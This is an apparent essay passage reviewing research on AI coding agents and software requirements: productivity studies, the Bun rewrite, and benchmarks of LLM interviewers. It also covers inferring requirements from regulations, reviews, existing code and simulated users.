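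Knowledge of the field cannot settle choices on which reasonable customers differ. If the line between the cash machine and the bank's computer fails, the machine can refuse all withdrawals, which annoys customers, or allow small ones, which will leave some accounts overdrawn. A model trained on everything written about cash machines could list both options, but the right one depends on how much this bank is willing to lose to keep its customers happy, and perhaps nobody at the bank has thought about that yet. The model can prompt the bank for a decision, search its documents for a policy, or guess. It will have to do so again later, because what users want changes. Rich and Waters concluded that automatic programming systems would need to explain the assumptions they had added, so that users could correct them.

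### More code than releases

Field data on coding agents can show where human effort limits output, although the published studies don't measure requirements work directly. The largest, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), covers more than 100,000 developers. They combined public activity on GitHub, the main site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which tool. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' activity changed.

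The effects shrink at each step towards the finished product. Developers using every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests (changes submitted for others to review and merge). They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and put out only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions meant for users).

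By the formula above, if the rest of the work became 2.8 times faster and releases rose 1.3-fold, the share that did not speed up was about 0.64. Using lines of code as the measure of speed gives about 0.75. These are rough estimates based on averages from different groups of developers, and the share includes review and coordination as well as specification. The estimates may also be too high, because a project that already works as intended doesn't need twice as many releases.

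Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, extra code can't make up for a shortage of human effort at all, and at one or above, unlimited code would give unlimited output. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, so each is a poor substitute for the other. In their model, the speed-up formula corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 with human effort at the later stage held fixed. At 0.25, with the same share of 0.3 for human work, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage only about 1.5-fold. This figure is probably too low, because in practice developers can move time from coding to the later stages.

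Demirer and colleagues' evidence on demand for the software comes closer to requirements. They followed four marketplaces for apps and other software, and found more new applications from mid-2025 but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. This is what one would expect if software had become easy to build but it was still hard to know what people need. It would fit equally well if people take time to discover new apps, and the researchers can't distinguish the two explanations with their data. They also had to leave out software that companies build for internal use, where the people who need it are close at hand and the result might differ.

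### Who reviewed the pull requests

At one mid-sized software firm, the bottleneck appeared in code review. The firm's chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied the firm's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers adopted the AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after adoption and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

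Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to the tools in their main estimate. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent at adoption, and the rest of that increase built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted gave smaller effects, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. The company gave its developers unlimited access to the tools, so other firms would probably gain less.

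The total number of pull requests tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Some of the saved effort had moved to reviewers, as the claim predicts. But the company then handed much of the reviewing to machines. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from around 19 to 84 per cent. Developers reverted changes at roughly the same rate as before, which counts against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversions are a crude measure and would miss slow damage or a working feature that nobody wanted. Reviewers mostly check whether the code is sound, and someone has usually decided what to build before the pull request exists.

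Two differences between groups may reflect who knows what the software should do and whether that knowledge is written down. Adoption raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. Old code may be harder for an agent because many of the reasons behind it were never recorded, though He and colleagues note that the newer repositories also use more modern technology. Managers gained most, at about 86 per cent, though there were only 42 of them and most had been writing little code. Managers are often closer to the need than the engineers who work for them, so a tool that takes over the coding may reduce the number of people between the need and the code.

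The developers were active on more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, and more of their activity fell outside office hours. Since pull requests had doubled, the active days behind each one roughly halved. Rich and Waters anticipated this when they wrote of software's extreme elasticity of demand, meaning that people would use any gain in productivity to attempt larger systems. Busy programmers are therefore poor evidence that effort merely moves, because effort per program can fall a long way while total effort stays the same or rises.

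The amount of machine-written code is an equally poor guide to the effort saved. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an analysis of 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers, estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, while quarterly output rose by only 3.6 per cent.

### A program that served as its own specification

The most dramatic recorded saving came from a project in which people had already made nearly every choice. Bun is a set of tools for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), described how he used the language model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of the model ran in parallel and rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, with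 two adversarial reviews of each commit. None of the code compiled at first, and Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in about 12 hours.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has run on the Rust version since June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed", and found a version number in his own copy that supports the claim that Claude Code had switched. Anthropic owns Bun, makes Claude and employs Sumner, so Sumner is an interested party, and a few weeks without obvious problems don't rule out rare faults. Even so, nobody could have translated half a million lines by hand nearly that fast.

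Sumner did not have to describe what Bun should do, because the old code already specified it, down to the details that a written description would have left open. Many of those were details nobody remembered deciding. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* notes that rebuilding software from a written specification is difficult partly because users come to rely on behaviour that the developers never promised. A translation keeps most of that behaviour by default. In the formula, *s* was close to zero, so the gain could approach *k*.

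Most projects don't start from such an answer sheet. Brooks thought that clients who ask for a new system that works just like their old manual one never want exactly that. Sumner, however, wanted the port to work almost exactly like the existing Bun. The years since April 2021, when he wrote his first line of Zig, had gone partly into coding by hand and partly into working out what Bun should do, and the port saved only the hand-coding.

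The claim that effort only moves therefore fails, because it assumes that only people can settle the choices a short description leaves open. A program does settle far more choices than the description contains, and something has to settle each one. But compilers, database engines and language models now settle most of them acceptably, and an existing program can supply many of the rest. People are still needed for choices that depend on what particular stakeholders want, when neither general knowledge nor any record reveals the answer. A machine may be able to ask the stakeholders, but the answer still comes from a person. No study covered here measured how much of a project these choices take up.

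People cannot make some choices either. The missile-defence software Parnas wrote about would have had to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics the defenders could not know before the attack. He thought automatic programming would not help, because nobody had the information needed to write a trustworthy specification.

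## Eliciting requirements by interview

When a choice depends on what the client wants, an analyst usually has to ask. Analysts do most of this in interviews, asking stakeholders how they work now and what the new system should do for them.

An interviewer has to cover every topic that matters in enough depth, notice vague or contradictory answers, and write down the results for people who weren't there. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) describes how interviewers can spend so long on one topic that they miss others, or jump between topics and learn little about any. They also have to work out the next question while listening to an answer. Shen and colleagues arranged 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Of the 146 follow-up questions, 104 depended on at most one earlier turn, and all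 but two on at most four. The researchers suggest that interviewers may not have the capacity to use more. A language model can reread the whole conversation before each question, so it might have an advantage.

Clients leave things out for several reasons. Experts become less aware of how they do something as they get better at it, and people can report only what comes to mind at the time. A third reason, noted in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), a study of interviews in industry, is that stakeholders often describe workflows and difficulties without naming the software capability that would help. In all these cases the right question may bring out what is missing, but if the client hasn't decided yet, a question can only prompt a decision.

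### How a language model conducts an interview

The simplest automated interviewer is a language model with a short set of instructions. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) built one from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a three-sentence prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of interviewer, tells it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", and limits it to one question at a time, or two on the same topic. In earlier drafts of the prompt, the model behaved like an assistant and waited for the user to take the lead, so the researchers told it to ask actively. It then sometimes overwhelmed people with several questions at once, so they added the limit.

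The interview starts with a request, such as for a website that searches for stocks and generates reports. The model responds with a question. After each answer from the client, the model reads the whole transcript before writing the next question. When the model judges that it has enough information, it ends the interview, ideally with a summary that the client can correct.

The transcript is the only record of what the model has learned, so nobody can look up which topics it considered and dropped. It is equally hard to check why the model decided to stop. When clients in Korn and colleagues' interviews seemed short of time or interest, the model ended the interview quickly, even if it had not yet given a summary or asked who else to talk to. Ending early is polite to the client but can lose information.

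### Students in the role of clients

Korn and colleagues tested their interviewer on university students, mostly of computer science, who completed 33 interviews. Each student read a description of a client and then played that client in a text chat. In 15 interviews the client was a hair and nail salon that needed software for appointments and staff schedules, and in 18 it was a company with three ski resorts that needed online booking and management. The researchers checked the interview summaries against lists they had drawn up of 8 requirements for the salon and 12 for the resorts.

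With the three-sentence prompt, the interviews elicited 61 per cent of the requirements fully and another 13 per cent in part. A much longer prompt, with a five-step guide to interviewing, did not significantly change the number found, but it did change the style of the interviews. About 60 per cent of the questions under the short prompt responded to specific things the client had said or introduced new ideas, compared with 43 per cent under the long one. The long prompt led to more reliable summaries and fewer overlong questions.

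Participants also rated the interviews for common faults, such as vague questions or a missing summary. Korn and colleagues compared these ratings with those from an earlier study of 18 interviews conducted by students trained on the same list of faults, and concluded that the model made a similar number of mistakes. However, different people rated the two sets, and the human interviewers were students rather than professionals. The comparison also covered only mistakes, so there is no human figure to compare with the 61 per cent.

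A trained analyst would probably avoid some of the model's faults. In one interview it estimated the project's price when the client asked, with no basis for the figure. In another it asked for an email address to arrange a follow-up meeting. Korn and colleagues also trained an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 50 transcripts of student interviews. That model lost track of the conversation and once switched languages, which they attributed to the mixed quality of the transcripts.

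### Asking a better next question

Shen and colleagues studied single questions rather than whole interviews. The interviewees spoke unscripted about their own habits, and the interviewers had at least two years' experience in software engineering. At 20 points in these conversations, GPT-4o wrote the next question from the preceding turns. Two groups of 64 people rated either the model's questions or the interviewers' own on six-point scales. The model's questions scored slightly higher for relevance, clarity and how informative an answer they would encourage, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

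For a second experiment, which gave more guidance, Shen and colleagues compiled common interviewer mistakes from 14 earlier papers and chose 14 that concern follow-up questions and their wording. These include failing to ask about alternatives, accepting an unclear answer, using jargon and asking the client to design the solution. GPT-4o and a human analyst each identified mistakes in the original questions and wrote replacements that avoided them. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the model's replacement in 87 of 128 pairs (68 per cent). They also rated the model's questions more relevant, clearer and more informative.

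This shows that a model can write good follow-up questions when it knows which mistake to avoid, but avoiding every mistake at once is harder. When GPT-4o tried to avoid all 14 mistakes together, only one of its 30 questions did so by its own assessment, though 28 avoided at least 11. The human questions in the preference test also came from a single analyst who had not taken part in the interviews. More importantly, nobody put the new questions to the interviewees. Members of the public judged how informative the questions looked, so the test doesn't show whether the answers would have revealed anything new.

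### Clients with a hidden list

Interviews with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so later researchers replaced the client with a language model. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 interview scenarios built from detailed descriptions of websites, such as shops, dashboards and learning platforms. Three doctoral students rewrote each description as a full list of requirements, then wrote a short opening request that kept the main functions but left out details. These details became the hidden requirements, 632 in all, or about six per website. Each concerned the user's interaction with the site, its content or its visual style.

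The simulated client is given the hidden requirements but reveals one only when a question bears on it. It answers any other question by politely saying that it doesn't care. The interviewer has up to 20 turns and can use each one to ask a single question or end the interview. Another model checks each question against the requirements still hidden.

Of the seven models tested, DeepSeek V3.2 found 32 per cent of the hidden requirements, and the others found between 8 and 19 per cent. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its 20 turns but found only 13 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six and found 8 per cent. Instructions to reason step by step before each question made most of the interviews shorter but did not reliably raise the share found. The share found also varied by type of site, from 5 per cent for online shops to 27 per cent for dashboards.

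Few models found any requirements about visual style, and the best found only 1 per cent of them. By comparison, DeepSeek found nearly half of the requirements about interaction and content. The models' training evidently covered website colours and layouts, so the most likely explanation is that their questions rarely dealt with visual style.

The same research group in effect tested that idea by giving the interviewer a structured checklist. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the system, OntoAgent, which stores interview experience as a three-level tree. The top level contains the broad aspects of interaction, content and style. The second contains dimensions such as search or login, and the third contains details to settle, such as how to sort search results. A language model builds the lower two levels from example descriptions of websites.

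An OntoAgent interview runs as follows:

1. The system scores the entries in the tree against the client's opening request, so that it can start with what the client seems to care about.
2. Before each question, it ranks the remaining entries again in light of the conversation and picks the most promising one.
3. The language model turns that entry into a question that fits the conversation.
4. If the client confirms the need, the system records it. If the client rejects it, the system removes that entry and any others that no longer apply. A client who doesn't want user accounts gets no questions about login details.
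5. After a set number of rejections within one aspect, the system asks whether the client has any other needs there. If not, it removes the whole aspect.
6. The interview ends when no entries remain or it reaches the limit on turns.

On the 101 website scenarios, GPT-5.1 found 13 per cent of the hidden requirements without OntoAgent and 69 per cent with it. Adding only the tree, without the scoring, ranking and pruning, raised the total to 41 per cent. OntoAgent found 55 per cent of the hidden style requirements. Six other models found between 55 and 68 per cent of all hidden requirements when used with the system. Claude Opus 4.5 found 8 per cent alone and 63 per cent with OntoAgent.

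Better instructions helped even without a tree. GPT-5.1 found 39 per cent with Korn and colleagues' three-sentence prompt and 52 per cent with a prompt based on Shen and colleagues' mistake types. The low scores in the original test therefore mostly reflect what the models did by default rather than what they could do.

OntoAgent had some advantages in this test that it wouldn't have in most projects. Its three top-level aspects are the same three categories the benchmark uses for hidden requirements. Its examples also came from the same collection as the test scenarios, with the examples taken from the training portion and the scenarios from the test portion. The two portions don't overlap, but their descriptions were probably similar in what they mention and leave out. An experienced web designer has a similar advantage with a new website, but a tree made from websites would be of little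 use for a payroll system. In a small additional test, six students played the salon and ski-resort clients and rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, against 5.1 for the best alternative.

### From an interview to working software

Finding a requirement is useful only if the software then meets it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps on 100 tasks taken from jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, extracted the requirements from the original requests and conversations between clients and freelancers, and two people from the industry checked the tasks for consistency.

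The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some files, and interviews a simulated client with no limit on the interview's length. The client answers focused questions in full and corrects false assumptions. If the agent asks for the entire specification, the client asks which part to discuss first. Another model reviews each of the client's replies before the agent sees it.

After the interview, the researchers make two copies of everything the agent has learned. One copy goes to a run that builds the software without asking further questions. The task counts as passed only if the program passes every acceptance test (an automated check of its behaviour). The other copy goes to a run that answers written questions about the requirements. A correct answer earns full credit and a partial one earns half. Keeping the runs separate prevents the questions from giving the builder hints.

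Astra did best of the nine models, passing 67 per cent of tasks and scoring 87.5 per cent on the requirement questions. The lowest pass rate was 39 per cent, and the lowest score on the questions was 71.8 per cent. Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, which passed 63 per cent of tasks, is well within the margin of error. Astra also helped write the tasks, tests and model solutions, which could have favoured it.

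To see how much the interview contributed, Li and colleagues tested two of the weaker models under three conditions. The agent either couldn't talk to the client, held the usual interview, or received the complete requirements at the start.

| Model and measure | No interview | Interview | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, requirement questions | 41% | 72% | 93% |
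| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, requirement questions | 35% | 73% | 96% |

Interviews closed more than half the performance gap between working from the opening request alone and working from the complete requirements. For Luna, the remaining 26 points are roughly what was lost to incomplete or misunderstood interviews. Another 25 tasks failed even with the complete requirements, so Luna's failures after an interview divide about equally between eliciting and building. Flash lost 32 points in eliciting and 29 in building. The researchers did not run this comparison on Astra, which may lose less at either stage.

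The near-zero scores without an interview probably exaggerate how much ordinary clients would lose by skipping it. The tests call the program with fixed forms of input and output, and the agent has to learn some of those details from the client. A program that did what the client wanted could still fail because it took its input in another form.

Agents were more likely to meet requirements they understood. When an agent answered a question about a requirement correctly, its software passed the corresponding tests in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the answer was incorrect, the range was 34 to 68 per cent. However, a correct answer did not guarantee correct code. In one task, Luna correctly explained that badly formed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program first converted its input to a list,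 which turned one kind of invalid data into a valid empty history, so the error never appeared.

In this test, agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 per cent and Flash's from 39 to 13. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. The result isn't evidence against the prototypes that Brooks recommended, because the simulated client only answered questions and did not try out the unfinished software.

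### Why the scores cannot be compared

The two figures, a third and nearly nine-tenths, are only months apart but measure different things. The models did improve, but the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much better they became at understanding what clients want.

| Test | Who answers | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korn and colleagues, short prompt | A student with a written role | The interview summary fully covers a listed requirement | 61% |
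| Jin and colleagues, ReqElicitGym | A model that reveals hidden details only when asked | A question bears on a hidden requirement | 8–32% |
| Li and colleagues, disclosure | A model with the complete requirements | The client's replies state a hidden requirement in full | 34–54% |
| Li and colleagues, requirement questions | The same model | The agent answers a question about a requirement | 72–88% |

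ReqElicitGym scores an agent only on requirements that the opening request left out, so an agent that asks nothing gets zero. SWE-Clar's requirement questions also cover what the agent can learn from the request or the files, and partial answers earn half credit. The agent can also see from each question which topic to think about. Without any interview, Luna scored 41 per cent on these questions and Flash scored 35 per cent.

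The disclosure figures are the closest match to ReqElicitGym's. By the end of the interview, the client had fully stated between 34 and 54 per cent of the requirements that were hidden at the start. The comparison is still limited in important ways, because SWE-Clar's agents could read files and ask several related questions at once, with no limit on the interview's length. Li and colleagues also excluded design work that would be hard to score objectively, while much of the difficulty in ReqElicitGym came from visual style.

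Results with Korn and colleagues' prompt suggest more directly how much the test matters. The interviewer elicited 61 per cent of requirements when it used GPT-4o and interviewed students, but only 39 per cent when it used the newer GPT-5.1 and interviewed simulated clients. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have been the worse interviewer. The students' requirements were probably broader and easier to find, and people may volunteer things that the simulated client withholds.

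### Clients who have no list

A simulated client can only test whether an interviewer finds the requirements already on its list. Jin and colleagues checked their client in ReqElicitGym against people by replaying the interviewers' side of 33 conversations and comparing whether the simulation and the person revealed a requirement at the same points. Agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But 15 of the interviews were about the salon and 18 about the ski resorts, the same numbers as in Korn and colleagues' study, so the "real users" were probably students who were playing a part and had a list too. The researchers also told the simulation which questions were relevant, which would have made agreement easier.

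Even the students sometimes couldn't answer the model's questions. One wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, so the model proposed a sequence of screens. Another had to check with colleagues what their existing software was called. Real clients would be unsure more often. If the model suggests a loyalty scheme and an undecided client agrees, it is hard to tell whether the client already needed one or the suggestion created the need. Korn and colleagues noticed that their model's suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. The simulated tests don't show how often this would happen, because a client with a fixed list can't be led in this way.

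The fixed list can also penalise a good interviewer. If a question would make a real client realise they need something that isn't on the list, the simulated client replies that it doesn't care. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, domain experts thought that on average 75 per cent of the unstated requirements a model inferred from interviews could usefully automate work or save time. ReqElicitGym would have given no credit for any that weren't on its list. But an expert's view that a feature could be useful doesn't establish that a stakeholder wants it. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which users of programming tools wrote requirements, GPT-4o revised them, and the same users judged whether the revisions expressed what they needed.

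Real clients also change their minds. Where that happened in the Upwork conversations, Li and colleagues kept only the final version, and they leave changing requirements to future work. In conversations where requirements emerged after the opening request, 69 per cent of those requirements had appeared by the end of the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came later. Luna and Flash did badly when they mixed questions with coding, even though the client never changed its mind, so a client who did would probably cause them more trouble.

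None of these experiments tested an interviewer on stakeholders who disagree. The ski company had managers at each resort, marketing staff and about 30 ski instructors, but one student spoke for all of them. SWE-Clar treats a real contradiction between requirements as a fault in the task. The simulated client has to report it to the benchmark's maintainers, and the agent never has to resolve it. In an ordinary project, such a contradiction might be the most useful finding from the interviews, and somebody would have to go back to the stakeholders who disagreed.

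## Inferring requirements without asking anyone

Sometimes nobody can go back to the stakeholders. The people who commissioned an old payroll program may have retired, and a phone app may have millions of users. An agent that questions nobody has to infer the requirements from existing evidence or from its training. This automates more of the work than a machine-run interview, in which a person still supplies the answers.

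### Conversations that have already taken place

Inferring requirements is easiest when somebody has already asked the questions and kept a transcript. *Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025) used 34 transcripts of interviews between students. The interviewee worked through tasks in a familiar web application, such as an email or music service, and described each step and its purpose. Afterwards, the interviewer listed the interviewee's goals.

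GPT-4o then did the same job from the transcript. In the main version it read four turns at a time, moving forward two turns each time, because models tend to overlook the middle of a long text. The researchers ran the extraction ten times, since each run missed some goals that others caught. They grouped similar goals automatically and kept one from each group. GPT-4o then arranged the goals in a *goal model*, a diagram that links each broad goal to the narrower ones that help achieve it.

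GPT-4o found 173 of the interviewers' goals and missed 76. It also found 30 that the interviewers had overlooked. Sharfuddin and Breaux report that it matched 62.0 per cent of the interviewers' goals, but 173 out of 249 is about 69 per cent. Their figure appears to be 173 as a share of all 279 goals in the two lists combined. GPT-4o traced goals to the transcript with 98.7 per cent accuracy, but its links in the diagram were less reliable. A researcher judged 227 of the 300 links it proposed to be correct.

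The interviewers' lists were not a perfect standard either. One included searching for songs by title, although the interviewee had talked about searching by mood and by keyword. When an interviewee mentioned being unable to save or read posts offline, GPT-4o listed offline saving and reading as a goal. The researchers counted this as an error because the interviewee had described an obstacle. An analyst in the room could have asked whether offline access mattered, but a model working from a transcript can find only the needs that came up and cannot ask about the unclear ones.

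### Laws, contracts and standards

Some requirements come from published laws and bind a project whether or not any user mentions them. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) applied GPT-5 to every clause of two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. The model first classified each clause by whether it implied anything about how software must behave. For clauses that did, it derived the requirements and explained them in plain language. For example, an engineer would want two requirements from the GDPR's right to have personal data erased "without undue delay", one about deletion and another about timing.

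Six requirements engineers had labelled the 972 clauses by hand. GPT-5 agreed with them on 83 per cent of the GDPR's clauses and 80 per cent of the AI Act's. Nearly all its errors were false alarms, 61 in the GDPR and 113 in the AI Act. The accuracy figures imply that it missed about six relevant clauses in the GDPR and almost none in the AI Act. The low number of misses is reassuring because the system drops missed clauses without notifying the user.

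The derived requirements were not as good. On a scale from 1 to 5, the engineers rated their correctness at 3.74 for the GDPR and 3.54 for the AI Act. The low scores came mainly from clauses with exceptions or conditions, and from clauses that grant a right without describing what a system must do. One derived requirement read "The system shall respect the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", which doesn't tell a programmer what to build. The model saw only one clause at a time, so it could not look those paragraphs up. None of the engineers had formal legal training, so a lawyer might have rated the requirements differently.

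Another system, XTRAREG, covered only two GDPR rights. Nair and Anish report that it reached correctness rates of 82 and 86 per cent when compared with requirements experts had extracted. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that models had written from food-safety rules. They rated the specifications highly overall but found omitted clauses and invented details.

Documents of this kind are a good source of obligations, prohibitions and definitions, but they give little help in choosing between two designs that both comply. The erasure clause does not specify a number of days, so somebody has to find a limit elsewhere or set one.

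### App reviews and issue trackers

User feedback can reveal problems that no law or contract would mention. The usual first step is to sort it by type. For example, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) classifies a complaint that an app crashes when saving a form as a bug report, and a wish that the app would save progress automatically as a feature request.

In *From Reviews to Requirements*, Sakib, Akhand and colleagues (2026) had three older models turn 1,000 reviews of health apps into user stories. A user story is a one-sentence requirement in the form "As a [role], I want [feature] so that [benefit]". Two experts in agile development, which relies on such stories, wrote 183 for comparison, and an automatic classifier scored both sets. The models' stories scored higher than the experts' on most measures of form, such as containing nothing superfluous (0.94 against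 0.83), but slightly lower on independence from other stories (0.26 to 0.29 against 0.32) and on uniqueness (0.29 to 0.31 against 0.33).

The overlap is unsurprising, because the models wrote one story for each review and never compared reviews. A later step could merge the duplicates. A more worrying problem is that a well-formed story needs a benefit, and a review like the one about the crashing form doesn't give one, so the model has to make it up. Nobody asked the reviewers whether the stories expressed what they wanted, so the scores mostly measure how well the stories read.

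Reviews and issue trackers, the public lists where people report faults and request changes, are most useful for finding irritations and missing features. They contain little from people who gave up on the app or never tried it. People who are content with how a feature works also have little reason to write about it, so a developer may learn that they need it only after breaking it.

### Existing software

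Existing software records what people have been using. Researchers call the recovery of specifications from code or its behaviour *specification mining*. An older tool, Daikon, runs a program many times and reports properties that held on every run. Language models can also read the code. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) reports that a system called SpecGen generated specifications that a verifier could check for 279 of 385 programs. A successful check means that the specification matches the code, so a specification that accurately describes a bug would also pass.

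Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, tested whether a model could infer what a program was meant to do from what it did. They used four versions of each of 50 short programs: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with meaningless function names, and one with both changes. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a specification for each version three times. It failed to identify the program's purpose in only three of nearly 600 attempts. With the original names, it detected the planted bug in 110 of 150 attempts.

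By default, however, DeepSeek-R1 then wrote the bug into its specification. One program was meant to test whether a word reads the same backwards, but it began by comparing the first letter with the invisible marker after the last one. The model detected this error but, treating the task as describing the code as given, wrote a specification for the faulty version. When Granberry and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for the intended behaviour, the model described a correct test.

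At least 30 of the programs were textbook exercises or well-known algorithms, so the model could often compare the code with a version it already knew. It did well on less familiar programs too. In the three attempts that failed, the bug had made the program look like a different but sensible one, and nothing remained to show that this was unintended.

Existing software is therefore an excellent source of details that nobody would think to write down, but it reveals little about needs it has never met. *AfterVibe* (2026) tries to recover more of the developer's intent from their conversation with the coding agent as well as from the code changes. That helps with new programs, but most old ones have no such conversation.

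### A missing cent

Suppose the tax rules let an invoicing program round tax either on each line or once on the total, and the program rounds each line to the nearest cent. At a rate of 20 per cent, three lines of €1.12 each carry 22.4 cents of tax, which the program rounds to 22, so the invoice shows €0.66 in tax. Rounding the total would give €0.67. Some customers report the missing cent as a fault. Others import the invoices into a ledger that also rounds line by line, and a change would leave them with thousands of mismatches.

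Two requirements are now possible. One is that the tax on an invoice equals the sum of the tax on each line, rounded line by line, which the program satisfies. The other is that it equals the tax on the total, rounded once, which the program does not satisfy. The code shows where the rounding happens, and a million more invoices would confirm it, but neither would show which requirement was intended. Familiarity helped with the backwards-reading test, but it doesn't help here because both methods are standard.

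The other sources narrow the question without settling it. Complaints come from the customers who want a change, so counting them would be misleading. An agent might find the ledger imports in usage logs. An old note in the code might record that a programmer chose line-by-line rounding to match the ledger, which would be strong evidence of what somebody wanted at the time but would not establish what the company wants now. Even if the agent knew all about both groups, someone would still have to decide whose convenience matters more, or whether to offer a setting and which method to make the default.

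Similar conflicts arise between programs. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Programming* that an application can stop working after an operating system update even though the operating system has no fault. The cause may be a misunderstanding about what each could expect from the other.

### Finding the outcome behind an instruction

In many projects the evidence does contain the answer, but an agent may not find it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. But the logs show that the shop has usually charged the customer by the time the request times out, so a simple retry would charge many people twice. The owner needs each order charged exactly once but hasn't realised it.

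The researchers built 64 tasks like this, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five, and in 39 per cent of tasks it covered none. Agents could question a simulated user, but that user didn't know the missing requirements either. Human reviewers checked that the project's files, records or test runs pointed to a single required behaviour in every case. The researchers therefore deliberately excluded problems like the missing cent.

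The eight strongest models met all five requirements in 61 to 83 per cent of tasks when given complete instructions, but in 3 to 28 per cent when given the partial instructions. Each model's rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. The share of individual requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points, because missing one requirement is enough to fail a task on the all-five measure.

The agents tried to infer what the instruction left out, and this helped. When the researchers told them to treat the instruction as complete, the share of requirements they met fell by 16 to 34 percentage points. After a failed attempt, the simulated user described a consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and the agent could try again, up to four submissions in all. By the end, the eight models had completed 23 to 63 per cent of the tasks. Most of this improvement came from the complaints. Agents fixed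 37 to 59 per cent of the reported problems by the next submission, but met at most 18 per cent of the remaining requirements before the user complained about them.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs, including some by weaker models, and found that 72 resulted from mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the violation but never corrected it. Better models could plausibly avoid most of these failures, since the necessary information was available, but they still couldn't work out how to round the tax when that information is missing.

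### Simulated users

When there are no records, a model can play the users. Elicitron, a system from 2024, was an early example. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (2024) describes how its language models play varied users, act out using a product, and report their actions, observations and difficulties. The system then interviews these simulated users with prepared questions and searches their answers for needs they haven't stated directly. Researchers have since used Elicitron as a baseline, and *iReDev* (2025) ran it with ten simulated users per scenario. The model invents these users' needs, whereas the simulated clients in the interview experiments had a list of requirements from a researcher.

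It is easier to test whether such inventions resemble real people on opinion surveys, where the real answers are available. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of real respondents and asked them to answer as those people would. They compared the models with simple statistical predictors, including a table of the most common answer for each demographic group. On American social attitudes, the best models only tied with the table. On questions about values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simple prediction.

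The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explains about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but about 67 per cent in one model's answers. *PersonaCite* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that models understate the differences within identity groups. A model can make both errors at once. In a simulated marketing decision, the models would have directed a team to the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases.

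Chen and colleagues studied attitudes rather than software needs, and tested only users defined by demographics. A persona built from someone's work records might do better. The models did reproduce the overall distribution of answers reasonably well. Simulated users therefore seem useful for suggesting difficulties that many people might have, but not for establishing that a particular group has them.

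### Needs that nobody wrote down

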